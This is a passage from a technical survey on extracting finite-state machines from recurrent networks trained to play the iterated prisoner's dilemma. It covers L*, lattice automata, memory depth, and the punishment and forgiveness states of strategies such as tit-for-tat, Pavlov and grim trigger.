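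After each round of splitting, CrySSMEx merges states that no recorded continuation distinguishes. This is risky when recordings are missing, because a state with no recorded outgoing transitions is compatible with every other state. Jacobsson and colleagues warn that one such state could collapse the whole machine back into a single state.

Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle (2025), in *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*, work in the opposite direction. They start with a tree that has a branch for each distinct recorded sequence and merge its states. Two states can merge if the network gives the same output in both and their hidden vectors point in nearly the same direction. They compare directions using 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the vectors, so the vectors' lengths have no effect. This method would wrongly allow the states at 0.06 and 0.62 in the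 one-number network to merge, because the two values have the same direction and the network cooperates at both.

The main advance of lattice automata is that they can handle observations that are real numbers. Each arrow carries an interval of values rather than a single symbol. If two recorded sequences pass through the same intervals but end in different outputs, the intervals are too coarse. The iterated prisoner's dilemma doesn't need intervals, but a variant in which players choose how much to contribute would.

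The method matched the networks' output perfectly in tests on all seven Tomita grammars, including the two on which the quantized bottlenecks of Koul and colleagues had trouble. For grammar 1, which is equivalent to grim trigger, Slimi and colleagues report one state instead of the usual two, because their automata can reject a string by having no arrow for it, so a permanent rejecting state is unnecessary. Under the same convention, a diagram of grim trigger would omit its defecting state.

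### L* and its two kinds of query

The best-known algorithm for query learning is L*, which Dana Angluin published in 1987. It uses two kinds of query. A membership query originally tests whether a string belongs to a set. In this game, it returns the network's move after a given history, which is C or D instead of "accept" or "reject". An equivalence query checks whether a proposed machine matches the network and, if it doesn't, returns a counterexample, a history after which their moves differ.

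L* relies on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, which Marzouk states for sets of strings. In terms of the game, two histories belong to the same state if the network would make the same moves after both, whatever the partner does next. The smallest correct machine has one state for each group of such histories. L* can't test every continuation, so it starts with very few and adds more when a counterexample shows that it has merged histories that belong to different states.

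The learner records the network's answers in an observation table. Each row is a history, each column is a continuation, and each entry is the network's move after that history followed by that continuation. Histories with identical rows share a state. The learner can propose a machine when extending any state's history by one more observation gives a row that already belongs to some state.

### A run on tit-for-two-tats

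Suppose a deterministic network plays tit-for-two-tats and observes only its partner's moves. A history here lists the partner's moves in order, so DDC means two defections followed by a cooperation.

L* begins with the empty history and no continuation. The network cooperates in the first round, after C, and after D. All three rows are the same, so the first machine has one state and always cooperates.

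An equivalence query returns the counterexample DD, after which the network defects and the machine cooperates. The machine is in the same state after the empty history and after D, but adding one defection to each history distinguishes them, because the network cooperates after D and defects after DD. L* therefore adds a column for "one more defection".

The row for D is now new, so it becomes a state, and L* has to fill in rows for DC and DD. The row for DD is new as well, which calls for rows for DDC and DDD. Both match existing rows, and the table is complete:

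| History | Network's move | Its move after one more defection | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | C | C | C₁ |
| C | C | C | C₁ |
| D | C | D | C₂ |
| DC | C | C | C₁ |
| DD | D | D | D |
| DDC | C | C | C₁ |
| DDD | D | D | D |

The same rows also give the machine's transitions. For example, the history D represents state C₂. If the opponent cooperates next, the history becomes DC, whose row matches C₁, and if the opponent defects, it becomes DD, whose row matches the defecting state. The result is the three-state machine for tit-for-two-tats, which passes a second equivalence query.

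The table has 14 entries, but filling them takes only 11 different histories, none longer than four rounds. If there are two possible observations and each counterexample adds one column, a machine of n states needs at most n(2n + 1) entries, or 21 for three states and 210 for ten. Analysing the counterexamples takes a few more queries.

If the network also receives its own moves as input, the same queries still work, because it can generate those moves itself. One could instead choose both players' moves and include histories in which the network defects by mistake. This would show how it responds to its own errors, but each round would have four possible observations instead of two.

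### Searching for counterexamples

Membership queries can be answered by running the network, but equivalence queries are harder because there are infinitely many histories to compare. Testing random histories could easily miss retaliation that occurs only after ten defections in a row, since ten random moves are all defections only once in 1,024 tries on average.

Weiss and colleagues use a partition of the network's hidden vectors into cells to search for counterexamples. They feed the same observations to the network and the proposed machine, tracking the cell and the state that each history reaches. If the outputs differ, the current history is a counterexample. If two histories lead to the same cell but to different states of the machine, some continuation must separate the two states, so they run the network on both histories followed by that continuation. If the network disagrees with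 the machine on either one, they have a counterexample. Otherwise, the network also distinguishes the two histories, so the cell was too coarse and has to be split.

Without a safeguard, the search would accept the wrong machine for the one-number network. At first there is a single cell. When L* proposes the machine that always cooperates, the search starts at h = 0, finds that one defection leads to the same cell and the same machine state, and stops. To prevent this, Weiss and colleagues give the search one example of each output at the start. Here the researcher would have to supply DD, or some other history after which the network defects.

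When L* then proposes the three-state machine, the values 0 and 0.62 share a cell but correspond to different states, C₁ and C₂. After one more defection, the machine's moves from these two states differ, and the network's moves match them. The machine is therefore right and the cell is too coarse, so the cell is split at about 0.31, halfway between the two values. A second conflict, between 0.62 and 0.775, causes a split at about 0.70. The search then finds no further conflict and accepts the machine, although this does not prove that the machine and the network agree after every history.

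For larger networks, the first split divides the space along several of the numbers that differ most, usually seven to ten. Each later split adds one cell by using a support vector machine, a standard classifier, to draw a curved border around the vector in question.

Because L* relies on the network's outputs, it separates two states only if the network responds differently to some pair of histories that lead to them. A poor partition may make the search miss a counterexample, but it cannot add a state to the machine. This is an advantage over the grid, whose borders can produce states.

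Weiss and colleagues recovered all seven Tomita grammars exactly, each in under two seconds, from networks with two layers of 100 hidden units. Of 54 further extractions from networks trained on random five- and ten-state machines, 36 produced exactly the right machine. One stopped too early, with two states instead of five.

No finite machine can recognize balanced parentheses at every depth, but within 400 seconds their search produced machines that were correct to a nesting depth of eight, compared with two or three for random testing. The search also exposed mistakes in networks that had made none on their training data. One network trained to recognize simple email addresses classified all 2,000 test strings correctly but wrongly accepted "25.net". Similarly, a network that seems to play tit-for-tat against familiar partners could depart from it after a history that those partners never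 produce.

L* does badly when the network has not learned a simple rule. It built a 134-state machine from the email network, with accuracy close to chance, before running out of time. L* adds states to account for every irregular answer, so it could produce a very large machine from a policy that plays tit-for-tat nearly all the time but has small quirks left over from training.

### Policies that choose at random

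If a policy draws its moves at random, a membership query should return the probability of cooperation rather than C or D. The researcher can read this probability from the network's output. With access only to the moves, the researcher would have to repeat the same history nearly 400 times to estimate a probability near one half to within five percentage points.

Standard L* merges only identical rows, so any difference in probability, however small, would create a separate state. For example, a policy might cooperate with probability 0.981 after ten rounds of mutual cooperation and 0.982 after eleven. Replacing each probability with the more likely move avoids this problem, but it can hide the network's response to a defection. Merging rows whose probabilities differ by less than a set tolerance keeps more information, but the result can depend on the order of merging. With a tolerance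 of 0.05, a probability of 0.90 matches 0.94 and 0.94 matches 0.98, but 0.90 does not match 0.98.

Another option is to change the type of machine. The weighted automata that Marzouk defines keep a list of real numbers, multiply it by a fixed matrix for each observation, and compute the output as a weighted sum. They can represent gradual changes in probability, but their memory, once again a list of numbers, is hard to read. In a probabilistic automaton, the numbers are the probabilities of being in each state. The deterministic version allows at most one next state for each symbol, which makes it much easier to draw.

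Marzouk's probabilistic automata generate strings, whereas a player has to respond to a partner's moves. The closest equivalent for this game is a Moore machine with deterministic transitions, in which each state has a probability of cooperation instead of a single action. Generous tit-for-tat then needs two states, one that always cooperates and one that cooperates with the fixed probability of forgiving. Lattice automata do not help here, since Slimi and colleagues' version has only two possible outputs.

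### Inferring a partner's machine during play

Inferring a player's machine from its moves is an older idea than most of this work on networks. In *Learning Models of Intelligent Agents*, Carmel and Markovitch (1996) designed an agent for repeated two-player games that assumes its partner is a finite automaton, infers a model of the automaton from the partner's responses, and computes the best strategy against that model. In *Exploration and Adaptation in Multiagent Systems* (1997), they tested such an agent in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. It did better than non-adaptive agents and reinforcement-learning agents, and deliberate exploration improved its results significantly.

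The payoffs show why exploration matters. An agent that has only ever cooperated with a tit-for-tat player can't tell it from a partner that always cooperates. At a continuation probability of 0.9, permanent defection would earn 50 against a partner that always cooperates, compared with 30 for cooperation, but only 14 against tit-for-tat. Yet defecting once to find out is risky, because a partner playing grim trigger would never cooperate again.

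A researcher who has a copy of the network can avoid this problem by resetting the hidden vector and starting again. The run of L* above needs these resets because all its histories start from the first round.

### How these methods compare with bottlenecks

The methods differ in the access they require and in what they produce.

| Method | Access needed | Amount of play needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
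| Grid | Hidden vectors and the function that updates them | One update for each cell reached and each observation | Separate machine |
| K-means, CrySSMEx, lattice automata | Recorded hidden vectors, observations and outputs | Enough matches to cover the relevant histories | Separate machine |
| L* with random testing | Moves after chosen histories | At most n(2n + 1) table entries for n states and two observations, plus the tests | Separate machine |
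| L* with the search of Weiss and colleagues | The same, plus hidden vectors and their updates | The same table entries, plus exploration of the cells | Separate machine |
| Quantized bottleneck | Hidden vectors and permission to alter the network | Recorded matches before and after insertion, plus training | Modified network and a table of its behaviour |

L* with random testing is the only one of these methods that works without access to hidden vectors, so it suits a network that a researcher can play against and restart but not inspect. It is also probably the easiest to try first on a small deterministic policy in this game, because it needs no training and few histories. Bottlenecks seem better suited to noisy policies, because fine-tuning can match a policy's probabilities without creating a new state for every small difference.

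The other methods leave the network unchanged, so researchers can only compare its moves with those of the separate machine. Clustering at least assigns each hidden vector to a state. L* defines its states purely by behaviour, so a researcher who wants to locate them inside the network has to record the hidden vectors that occur in each one.

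## What it means for a machine to remember a defection

An extracted table lists states and transitions but does not show which of them amount to a memory. The usual test is to change one move in a history and see whether the machine's later play can change as a result.

### Comparing two histories

Suppose two histories differ only in one round, where the partner defected in one and cooperated in the other. The machine remembers the defection if some continuation separates the states that the two histories lead to. A continuation is a sequence of further moves by the partner, the same after both histories, and it separates two states if the machine's moves from them differ at some point. The continuation can be empty, in which case the machine's next moves differ.

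Tit-for-tat passes this test with an empty continuation, since it defects after D and cooperates after C. Tit-for-two-tats cooperates after both, so its next move does not reveal whether it remembers the defection. But if the partner then defects, tit-for-two-tats defects after DD and cooperates after CD, which shows that it remembered the first defection while it was still cooperating.

In a minimized machine, every pair of different states has a continuation that separates them, so it is enough to check whether the two histories end in the same state. This check does not work before minimization. In the invented extraction from a network that plays tit-for-two-tats, the codes k₅ and k₆ distinguished exactly two defections in a row from three or more, but the network played the same way from both, so that difference is not a memory in the sense used here.

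Game theorists count states in the same way. *Finite Rationality and Interpersonal Complexity in Repeated Games* (Kalai and Stanford, 1988) measures a strategy's complexity by the number of distinct strategies it induces after all possible histories. This number equals the number of states in the smallest machine that can play the strategy. The strategy "always cooperate" induces only itself, so its smallest machine has one state and remembers nothing.

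A machine can also forget a defection. The table shows whether each machine still remembers a first-round defection after the partner has made further moves.

| Machine | No further moves | After C | After D | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | No | No | No | No |
| Tit-for-tat | Yes | No | No | No |
| Tit-for-two-tats | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Grim trigger | Yes | Yes | No | No |
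| Pavlov | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The row for grim trigger is correct, even though grim trigger never returns to cooperation after a defection. The first defection makes a permanent difference if the partner only cooperates afterwards. But if the partner defects twice, both defections fail the test, because the machine is in the same state after DD as after CD or DC. Changing either defection alone makes no difference, although the machine would still be cooperating if both had been cooperations. When a history contains several defections, it is therefore worth changing them together as well as one at a time.

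### Pavlov and the parity of defections

Only Pavlov remembers the first defection in every column of the table. If it observes only its partner's moves, it cooperates exactly when the partner has defected an even number of times.

Pavlov's state depends on whether its partner has defected an even or odd number of times, so changing any one of the partner's past moves puts Pavlov in the other state. If the partner's later moves stay the same, the two histories never lead to the same state again. Pavlov therefore remembers every defection for the rest of the match.

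A machine that switches between two states at each defection, and otherwise stays in the same state, has one bit of memory. It does not store when the defections happened or how many there were, and it is in the same state after two defections as after none. Its state therefore depends on every defection in the match, even though it keeps no record of any particular one.

Of the seven Tomita grammars, Koul and colleagues got imperfect machines only for the two that require a count over the whole string. Pavlov requires a count over the whole match, so a bottleneck might also have trouble with it, though this is only an inference.

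### Memory depth

Gaffney and colleagues give an algorithm that computes a strategy's memory depth from the transition table of its finite-state machine. They define memory depth as the smallest number of recent rounds that determines the strategy's next move, and they include the player's own moves in those rounds.

Suppose an observer knows the table but has seen only the last few rounds. The algorithm looks for the longest stretch of play that leaves the observer unsure between two states that would respond differently. Gaffney and colleagues wrote it for Mealy machines. For Moore machines, the same idea works as follows:

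1. Delete any state that the machine can never reach from its start state.
2. List all pairs of different states.
3. Draw an arrow from one pair to another if the two states in the first pair play the same action and the same move by the partner takes them to the second pair. No arrow leaves a pair whose states play different actions, because the observer could tell them apart by the machine's own move.
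4. Find the longest path that ends at a pair whose states play different actions. The depth is the number of pairs on this path. If the path can go round a loop, the depth is infinite, and if no pair plays different actions, the depth is zero.

For tit-for-two-tats, the pair {C₁, C₂} has an arrow to the pair {C₂, D}, because C₁ and C₂ both cooperate and a defection moves C₁ to C₂ and C₂ to D. No arrow leads into {C₁, C₂}, so the longest path contains two pairs and the depth is two.

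The algorithm's running time grows with the fourth power of the number of states. Gaffney and colleagues first describe a more direct method, which traces all possible pasts backward as a tree. The tree can grow exponentially, and it never ends if the depth is infinite.

To count only the partner's moves, one drops the condition that the two states play the same action. The pair of states in grim trigger then has an arrow to itself, because each state stays where it is when the partner cooperates, and this loop makes the depth infinite. After a thousand cooperations by the partner, grim trigger might be in either state, depending on the earlier moves. If the observer also knows grim trigger's own last move, one round is enough, because grim trigger defects if either player defected in that round. One round of both players' moves is also enough for Pavlov, which cooperates if the two moves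 were the same and defects otherwise.

The table compares depth with the number of Moore states. The switching machine is an example from Gaffney and colleagues, described below.

| Strategy | States | Depth in the partner's moves | Depth in both players' moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Grim trigger | 2 | Infinite | 1 |
| Pavlov | 2 | Infinite | 1 |
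| Tit-for-two-tats | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Switching machine | 3 | Infinite | Infinite |
| Defect after three defections in a row | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Copy the partner's move from three rounds ago | 8 | 3 | 3 |

The last two strategies have the same depth, but the one that copies the move from three rounds ago needs twice as many states. It has to distinguish all eight possible sequences of three moves, while the one that defects after three defections in a row only has to count the current run of defections, up to three.

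The switching machine has as many states as tit-for-two-tats but infinite depth. In its Mealy form, one state answers every move with C and the other copies the partner's move. The machine changes state each time the partner cooperates. Both states play C during a long run of mutual cooperation, so the observer cannot tell which state the machine will be in at the next defection, or whether it will retaliate.

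Infinite depth is common in practice. Gaffney and colleagues computed the depth of 17 machines in the Axelrod library and found that 13 have infinite depth, including all four that have only two Mealy states. The remaining four machines have a depth of two or three. A small diagram is therefore no evidence that a strategy depends only on recent events.

### Go-by-majority

Some strategies need infinitely many states. One is go-by-majority, which, as Axelrod implements it, defects if the partner has defected more often than cooperated. In the version used here, a tie leads to cooperation.

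No finite machine can play go-by-majority forever. Suppose one partner starts with five cooperations and another with eight, and both then defect six times. Go-by-majority defects against the first partner, whose defections outnumber its cooperations by six to five, but still cooperates with the second, who has cooperated eight times. The same argument works for any two different numbers of opening cooperations, because if both partners then defect one more time than the smaller number, the strategy responds to them differently. A machine would therefore need a separate state for each number, and so infinitely many states.

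A finite-state machine can still approximate go-by-majority. Suppose it tracks the partner's cooperations minus defections but keeps the count between −10 and 10, which takes 21 states. After 11 cooperations and then 11 defections, the true difference is zero, so go-by-majority cooperates. The machine's count stopped at 10 and then fell to −1, so the machine defects.

A finite machine is enough for a match of fixed length. Before the last of 100 rounds, the player has seen 99 moves, so the difference lies between −99 and 99, and 199 states suffice. Axelrod also includes versions that consider only the last 20 or 40 rounds. These have finite depth, but their machines can be very large because their states must record which move is about to drop out of the window. Forty moves can form about a trillion sequences, though minimization would merge some of them.

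In *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, Glynatsi, Nowak and Hilbe (2024) define a counting strategy as one that depends on how often the partner cooperated in the last n rounds but not on the order. In their evolutionary simulations, with n up to three, longer memory increased cooperation only when strategies could respond to the order of the partner's moves and not just to the count.

A real network cannot play go-by-majority forever. As *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) points out, a recurrent controller that runs at fixed numerical precision induces a finite-state machine. That machine can be far too large to draw, since a hidden vector of 32 numbers with 32 bits each has about 10³⁰⁸ possible values. The practical question is whether a much smaller machine describes the network's play well enough over matches of the relevant length.

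### What the network has to carry

A state in the machine does not have to correspond to anything the network carries over from earlier rounds. Tit-for-tat has two Moore states, but a network that plays it can ignore its previous hidden vector because its current observation is the partner's last move.

One can test for this by resetting the hidden vector every round. Normally the network computes hₜ₊₁ = f(hₜ, oₜ) and plays π(hₜ₊₁). In the test, the researcher replaces hₜ with the initial vector h₀, so the network plays

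π(f(h₀, oₜ))

and only the latest observation can affect its move. If its play stays the same after every history tested, it was not relying on anything from earlier rounds in those histories. If the network samples its moves, the researcher should compare the probabilities of cooperation, because the sampled moves could differ by chance.

A deterministic strategy can pass the test only if its memory depth is at most one, counting only the moves that the network observes. The networks in Crayton do not observe their own moves, so one that plays tit-for-tat could pass, but one that plays grim trigger or Pavlov would fail because it needs information from earlier rounds. A network that also observes its own last move could play any of the three strategies and pass.

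A network that plays grim trigger could keep the partner's defection in its hidden vector even though its own last move, which it also observes, would be enough. The extracted table cannot show whether the next state depends on the observation alone, because no observation ever follows both states. The cooperating state always produces a C and the defecting state always produces a D, and the next observation includes that move.

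A network may fail the test only because the reset creates an input that did not occur in training, since the initial vector normally appears with a start signal and not with a defection by the partner. Replacing hₜ with hidden vectors recorded in other matches can help check for this. If the network's move depends on which of these vectors it receives, the network is using information from earlier rounds. If it plays the same move with all of them and a different one only with h₀, the reset is probably the cause.

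The choice of observations affects how much memory a strategy requires. Garrido-Merchán makes the related point that experiments comparing recurrent networks with feed-forward ones compare sets of possible strategies rather than learning rules.

### The partner's move, the player's own move and the payoff

A machine that changes state after a defection may be responding to the partner's move, to its own move or to a low payoff. Some of these cases have names in evolutionary game theory. Baek, Jeong and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*, call a strategy reactive if it responds only to the partner's previous move, and memory-one if it also responds to the player's own previous move. *Characterisation of reactive Nash equilibria in repeated additive games* (2026) adds self-reactive strategies, such as the alternator, which depend only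 on the player's own previous move.

The table gives the next move of four strategies after each possible outcome of the last round, with the player's own move first.

| Strategy | CC | CD | DC | DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | C | D | C | D |
| Grim trigger | C | D | D | D |
| Pavlov | C | D | D | C |
| One-round punisher | C | D | C | C |

All four strategies respond in the same way if the player itself cooperated in the last round. Comparing CC with DC, and CD with DD, shows whether the player's own move matters, because the partner's move is the same within each pair. Only tit-for-tat responds identically within both pairs, so it is the only reactive strategy of the four.

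In ordinary matches, a deterministic network may never produce the necessary histories. For example, a network that always cooperates with a cooperative partner never reaches DC, where it defects and its partner cooperates. To produce that history, the researcher has to override one of the network's moves and include the substituted move in its next observation. Suppose a network appears to play grim trigger, and the researcher makes it defect once while its partner keeps cooperating. If the network returns to cooperation, it was responding only to its partner's defections. If it defects from then on, its own defection was enough to trigger the change. Networks of these two kinds would play identically in matches without mistakes.

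This experiment requires a network that observes its own moves. If the network observes only its partner's moves, replacing the move it chose with another has no effect on its hidden vector. The vector may still carry information about the move the network chose, but not about the move that replaced it.

Training can also favour memory of the network's own moves. Glynatsi and colleagues prove that against a partner who responds only to a player's last n moves, the player always has a best response that depends only on those same n moves. A network trained solely against tit-for-tat could therefore earn the highest possible payoff without remembering anything its partner did. A network trained against varied partners may need to remember their moves to work out which strategy it is facing.

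A memory of a low payoff is harder to separate from a memory of a defection. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player gets 1 or 0 exactly when the partner defects, so no history in the standard game distinguishes the two. The distinction becomes testable only if the network observes its payoffs and the researcher varies them, for example by sometimes awarding 1 for mutual cooperation.

Comparing a strategy's moves after CD and DD shows whether it responds specifically to the worst payoff. The partner defects in both outcomes, but the player scores 0 in CD, where it cooperated, and 1 in DD, where it also defected. Tit-for-tat defects after either outcome. The one-round punisher defects only after CD, so its defecting state records that the partner defected while the player was cooperating.

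## Which states punish and which forgive

A punishment state is a defecting state that the machine enters from cooperation because its partner defected. A state can record a defection without being a punishment state, as when tit-for-two-tats still cooperates after a single defection. Forgiveness is a route from a punishment state back to cooperation, and a description of it must specify which partner moves trigger it. A reader can check both in the transition table without knowing why the machine has those transitions.

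### Entry, length of stay and return

Replacing the partner's defection with cooperation tests whether the defection caused the machine to start defecting. If it did, the machine will keep cooperating after the replacement. The alternator fails this test because it switches from C to D whatever its partner does.

The last transition into a state does not always show whether that state punishes a defection. For example, the strategy that copies its partner's move from three rounds ago cooperates for two more rounds after a defection, then defects regardless of the partner's latest move. Only a comparison of whole histories shows that the earlier defection was the cause.

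A machine can stay in a punishing state for a fixed time or for a time that depends on the partner. The one-round punisher always leaves after one round, while tit-for-tat stays for as long as the partner keeps defecting. Two-tits-for-a-tat, the example machine in Kuan and Salecha's *Emergence and Stability of Self-Evolved Cooperative Strategies using Stochastic Machines*, defects until the partner has cooperated twice in a row.

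Some punishment states have no way out. The master's thesis *Understanding Sink State Formation in Finite State Machines Using the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Pipes, 2022) defines a sink state, also commonly called an absorbing state, as one whose transitions all lead back to itself. Pipes also allows a looser sense, in which a small group of states lead only to one another. If every state in such a group defects, minimization merges them into a single absorbing state. If some of them cooperate, the group is not a permanent punishment, because the machine can still cooperate.

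### One defection, three kinds of partner

The table gives each machine's moves in rounds 1 to 5. Each machine has been cooperating steadily when its partner defects in round 1. The partner then goes back to cooperating, keeps defecting, or defects once more and then cooperates.

| Machine | Partner plays DCCCC | Partner plays DDDDD | Partner plays DDCCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | CDCCC | CDDDD | CDDCC |
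| Grim trigger | CDDDD | CDDDD | CDDDD |
| Pavlov | CDDDD | CDCDC | CDCCC |
| One-round punisher | CDCCC | CDCDC | CDCCC |

Pavlov is hard to classify because its response to a defection depends on what the partner does next. If the partner returns to cooperating at once and keeps cooperating, Pavlov defects in every round, as grim trigger would, and earns 5 each time while the partner earns 0. Pavlov makes the same moves as the one-round punisher if the partner keeps defecting. The partner can restore cooperation only by defecting a second time, which gives both players 1 and returns Pavlov to its cooperating state.

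Whether Pavlov is forgiving depends on what its partner does, and the same is true of any machine extracted from a network. If a researcher tests a machine that plays Pavlov only with partners who defect once and then cooperate, it will look like grim trigger.

### Two copies after an accident

When the partner is itself a machine, its moves depend on the punishment it receives. Suppose two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and the first defects by accident in round 1. In round 2 the second player defects in return, while the first cooperates, because it is copying the second player's cooperation in round 1. In round 3 they swap roles:

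| Player | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First player | D (accident) | C | D | C | D |
| Second player | C | D | C | D | C |

Both machines forgive a partner after a single cooperation, but whenever one player cooperates, the other is defecting, so each now averages 2.5 points per round instead of 3. A second accident would break this pattern, restoring steady cooperation if the player due to defect cooperates, or leaving both defecting if the player due to cooperate defects.

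Two one-round punishers fall into the same alternation. Two grim triggers end in permanent defection, and so do two players of two-tits-for-a-tat, because each must see two cooperations in a row before it cooperates again, and neither ever does. Of these five strategies, only Pavlov returns to full cooperation with a copy of itself, because it leaves its punishment state when the other player defects a second time, as its copy does.

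A misread move can start the same sequence even if both players make the moves they intended. Garrido-Merchán notes that when players observe each other's moves only through noise, any rule that punishes defection must sometimes punish a partner who cooperated. A rule that sustains cooperation has to balance deterrence against the harm from these mistaken punishments.

### The patience that each punishment requires

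With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the lowest continuation probability δ that sustains cooperation is 1/2 for grim trigger and 2/3 for tit-for-tat, as Garrido-Merchán calculated. In general, if T is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating against a defector, the two thresholds are

grim trigger: (T − R)/(T − P)

tit-for-tat: (T − R)/(R − S)

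The second formula applies when its value is at least as high as the first's, as it is here. Otherwise permanent defection is more tempting, and the first formula applies to tit-for-tat as well.

Garrido-Merchán also shows how to find the best response to any fixed machine. Its opponent faces an ordinary decision problem with one situation for each of the machine's states. Against tit-for-tat, the two situations are "it will cooperate next" and "it will defect next". At δ = 0.6, the best plan is to defect in the first and cooperate in the second, which produces the alternation that undermines tit-for-tat at low δ. An extracted machine with ten states would give a ten-situation problem, which a computer can solve immediately.

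By the same calculation, neither Pavlov nor the one-round punisher can sustain cooperation with these payoffs, although both enter a punishment state after every defection that follows cooperation. A partner who defects in every round alternately earns 5 and 1 against either machine, for a total of (5 + δ)/(1 − δ²). This is more than steady cooperation earns whenever δ is below 1. At δ = 0.9, for example, constant defection earns 31.1 and steady cooperation earns 30. The δ required to sustain cooperation is (T − R)/(R − P), which is exactly 1 here but would be 1/3 if mutual cooperation earned 4 instead of 3.

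Two-tits-for-a-tat needs a δ of only 1/2, the same as grim trigger. One extra round of punishment thus removes the whole difference in δ between tit-for-tat and grim trigger, and the machine can still return to cooperation.

| Machine | What the partner must do to restore cooperation | Two copies after one accident | Lowest δ that sustains cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperate once | Alternate, averaging 2.5 each | 2/3 |
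| Two-tits-for-a-tat | Cooperate twice in a row | Defect forever, earning 1 each | 1/2 |
| Grim trigger | Nothing works | Defect forever, earning 1 each | 1/2 |
| Pavlov | Defect once more | Return to cooperation, earning 3 each | None below 1 |
| One-round punisher | Wait one round | Alternate, averaging 2.5 each | None below 1 |

With these payoffs, the machines that are best at deterring defection do worst after an accidental defection, and the only machine that recovers fully does not deter defection. Generous tit-for-tat is an attempt to balance deterrence and recovery.

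Even a permanent punishment fails to deter defection if the machine enters it too late. The worked example in the Axelrod documentation defects forever once its partner has defected twice in a row. A partner who alternates between defection and cooperation never triggers the punishment, and earns 5 for each defection and 3 for each cooperation. At δ = 0.9, the discounted total is 40.5, compared with 30 for steady cooperation.

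### Machines trained for tournaments

Researchers trained the machines described from here on directly as finite-state machines, rather than extracting them from networks. They therefore show which punishments score well in this game, but not how well extraction works. They are still useful for comparison because they show what punishment states look like when nobody has designed them.

In *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017) trained several kinds of strategy to score well against a library of more than 170 others. For the finite-state machines, they used an evolutionary algorithm that kept the 10 best machines in a population of 40, filled the other places with altered copies and combinations of them, and repeated this for 500 generations. Their 16-state machine came third in a tournament of 176 strategies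 with 200-round matches, averaging 2.95 points per round.

Two of the 16 states are never used. A defecting state among them would never punish an opponent, so one should delete unreachable states before looking for punishments.

State 4, which does belong to the working machine, is absorbing. Pipes points out that it defects after either move and always returns to itself. Harper and colleagues report that their best strategies never defect first but learn to retaliate quickly against the weaker ones. If so, the partner must have defected earlier in any match that ends in state 4, which makes the state a punishment without forgiveness.

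When Harper and colleagues reversed 5 per cent of all moves at random, this machine fell from third place to tenth. A second 16-state machine, which they had trained with such errors, came third in the noisy tournament and fifth in the ordinary one. An absorbing state is a plausible cause of the first machine's drop, since a single reversed move could send a machine there for the rest of a match. But Harper and colleagues did not test that state separately, and the two machines differ in many other transitions.

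### Defections that work as a handshake

A different training goal produced machines that defect without provocation. In *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018) trained three machines to take over a population. They simulated a Moran process, in which players with higher total payoffs are more likely to be copied. Each copy replaces a randomly selected player, until everyone plays the same strategy.

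One 16-state machine opens with C, C, D. It then cooperates only if its partner opened the same way. Knight and colleagues call such an opening a handshake, because it lets copies of the machine recognize each other.

The machine defects in round 3 even if the partner has cooperated twice, so the state behind that defection is not a punishment. After two opening cooperations, the machine also reverses the usual pattern by cooperating with a partner that defects in round 3 and defecting against one that cooperates. It does punish later, answering defection with defection if the partner has passed the handshake. A drawing of the machine therefore contains two kinds of defecting state with the same label, which a reader can distinguish only by the histories that lead to them.

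The second machine also has 16 states. Against a copy of itself, it plays C, D, D as a handshake and cooperates from then on. The third has eight states and no handshake. It tolerates a few defections and then defects for the rest of the match.

The preprint of the study, *Evolution Reinforces Cooperation with the Emergence of Self-Recognition Mechanisms* (2017), explains why a handshake has to include a defection. If the machine only cooperated in its opening moves, it could not be told apart from the many other strategies that never defect first. But defecting in the first round is unwise, because some strategies specifically punish it.

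In the preprint, when 13 of 14 players used the C, C, D machine, it took over the population with an average probability of 0.997, compared with 0.959 for the machine without a handshake. A strategy with no advantage or disadvantage would take over with probability 13/14, or about 0.929. But as a lone newcomer among 13 others, the C, C, D machine ranked 46th of the 164 strategies, while the machine without a handshake ranked 16th.

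A network trained against copies of itself might defect early as a handshake, a signal that helps copies recognize each other. Someone reading the extracted machine could mistake this defection for punishment. One check is to play the machine against a partner that always cooperates, because a defection in that match cannot be punishment for anything the partner did.

### The evolution of grim trigger

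Training small machines often produces grim trigger. Harper and colleagues got it when they trained a lookup table that used only the previous round. In the Moran study, training strategies with the same memory usually produced it too.

Kuan and Salecha watched it emerge in a population without any fixed library of partners. They evolved groups of 20 stochastic Moore machines that played only one another, with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1. In one run that they describe in detail, the population went through three phases:

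1. Machines that mixed cooperation with occasional defection did well.
2. The others became less and less forgiving, and mutual cooperation declined. Kuan and Salecha averaged the run over windows of five generations each, and from the 13th window onwards every machine had almost no chance of returning to cooperation after its partner had defected once.
3. Occasional defection stopped paying and became rare. By around the 22nd window, the machines played grim trigger and cooperated more consistently.

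Later mutants that forgave more or defected more did not spread. Most runs in which cooperation emerged ended the same way. Cooperation took hold when only the highest-scoring machines survived, but it did not become dominant when survival was random.

Kuan and Salecha conclude that any other strategy does better by not defecting against grim trigger. The fall in defection after the second phase fits this account. But deterrence does not explain why grim trigger replaced tit-for-tat, which would have deterred defection just as well. Both thresholds are 1/2 with these payoffs, and the simulation scores machines by their long-run average, which corresponds to a δ close to 1.

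Permanent defection may have spread in the first phase partly because it earned more by exploiting machines that went on cooperating most of the time. Grim trigger defects in every round after the first defection. Against a partner that cooperates 90 per cent of the time regardless of what the other player does, it averages 3.8 points, while tit-for-tat averages 2.9. Kuan and Salecha do not separate the effect of exploitation from that of deterrence.

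### How often training produces absorbing states

Pipes asked how often training produces sink states and whether the training method matters. The machines had 18 states and played 50-round matches. For each type of partner, Pipes trained 1,000 machines by evolution and 1,000 by reinforcement learning. Most of the partners defected at random with a fixed probability, and one played tit-for-tat.

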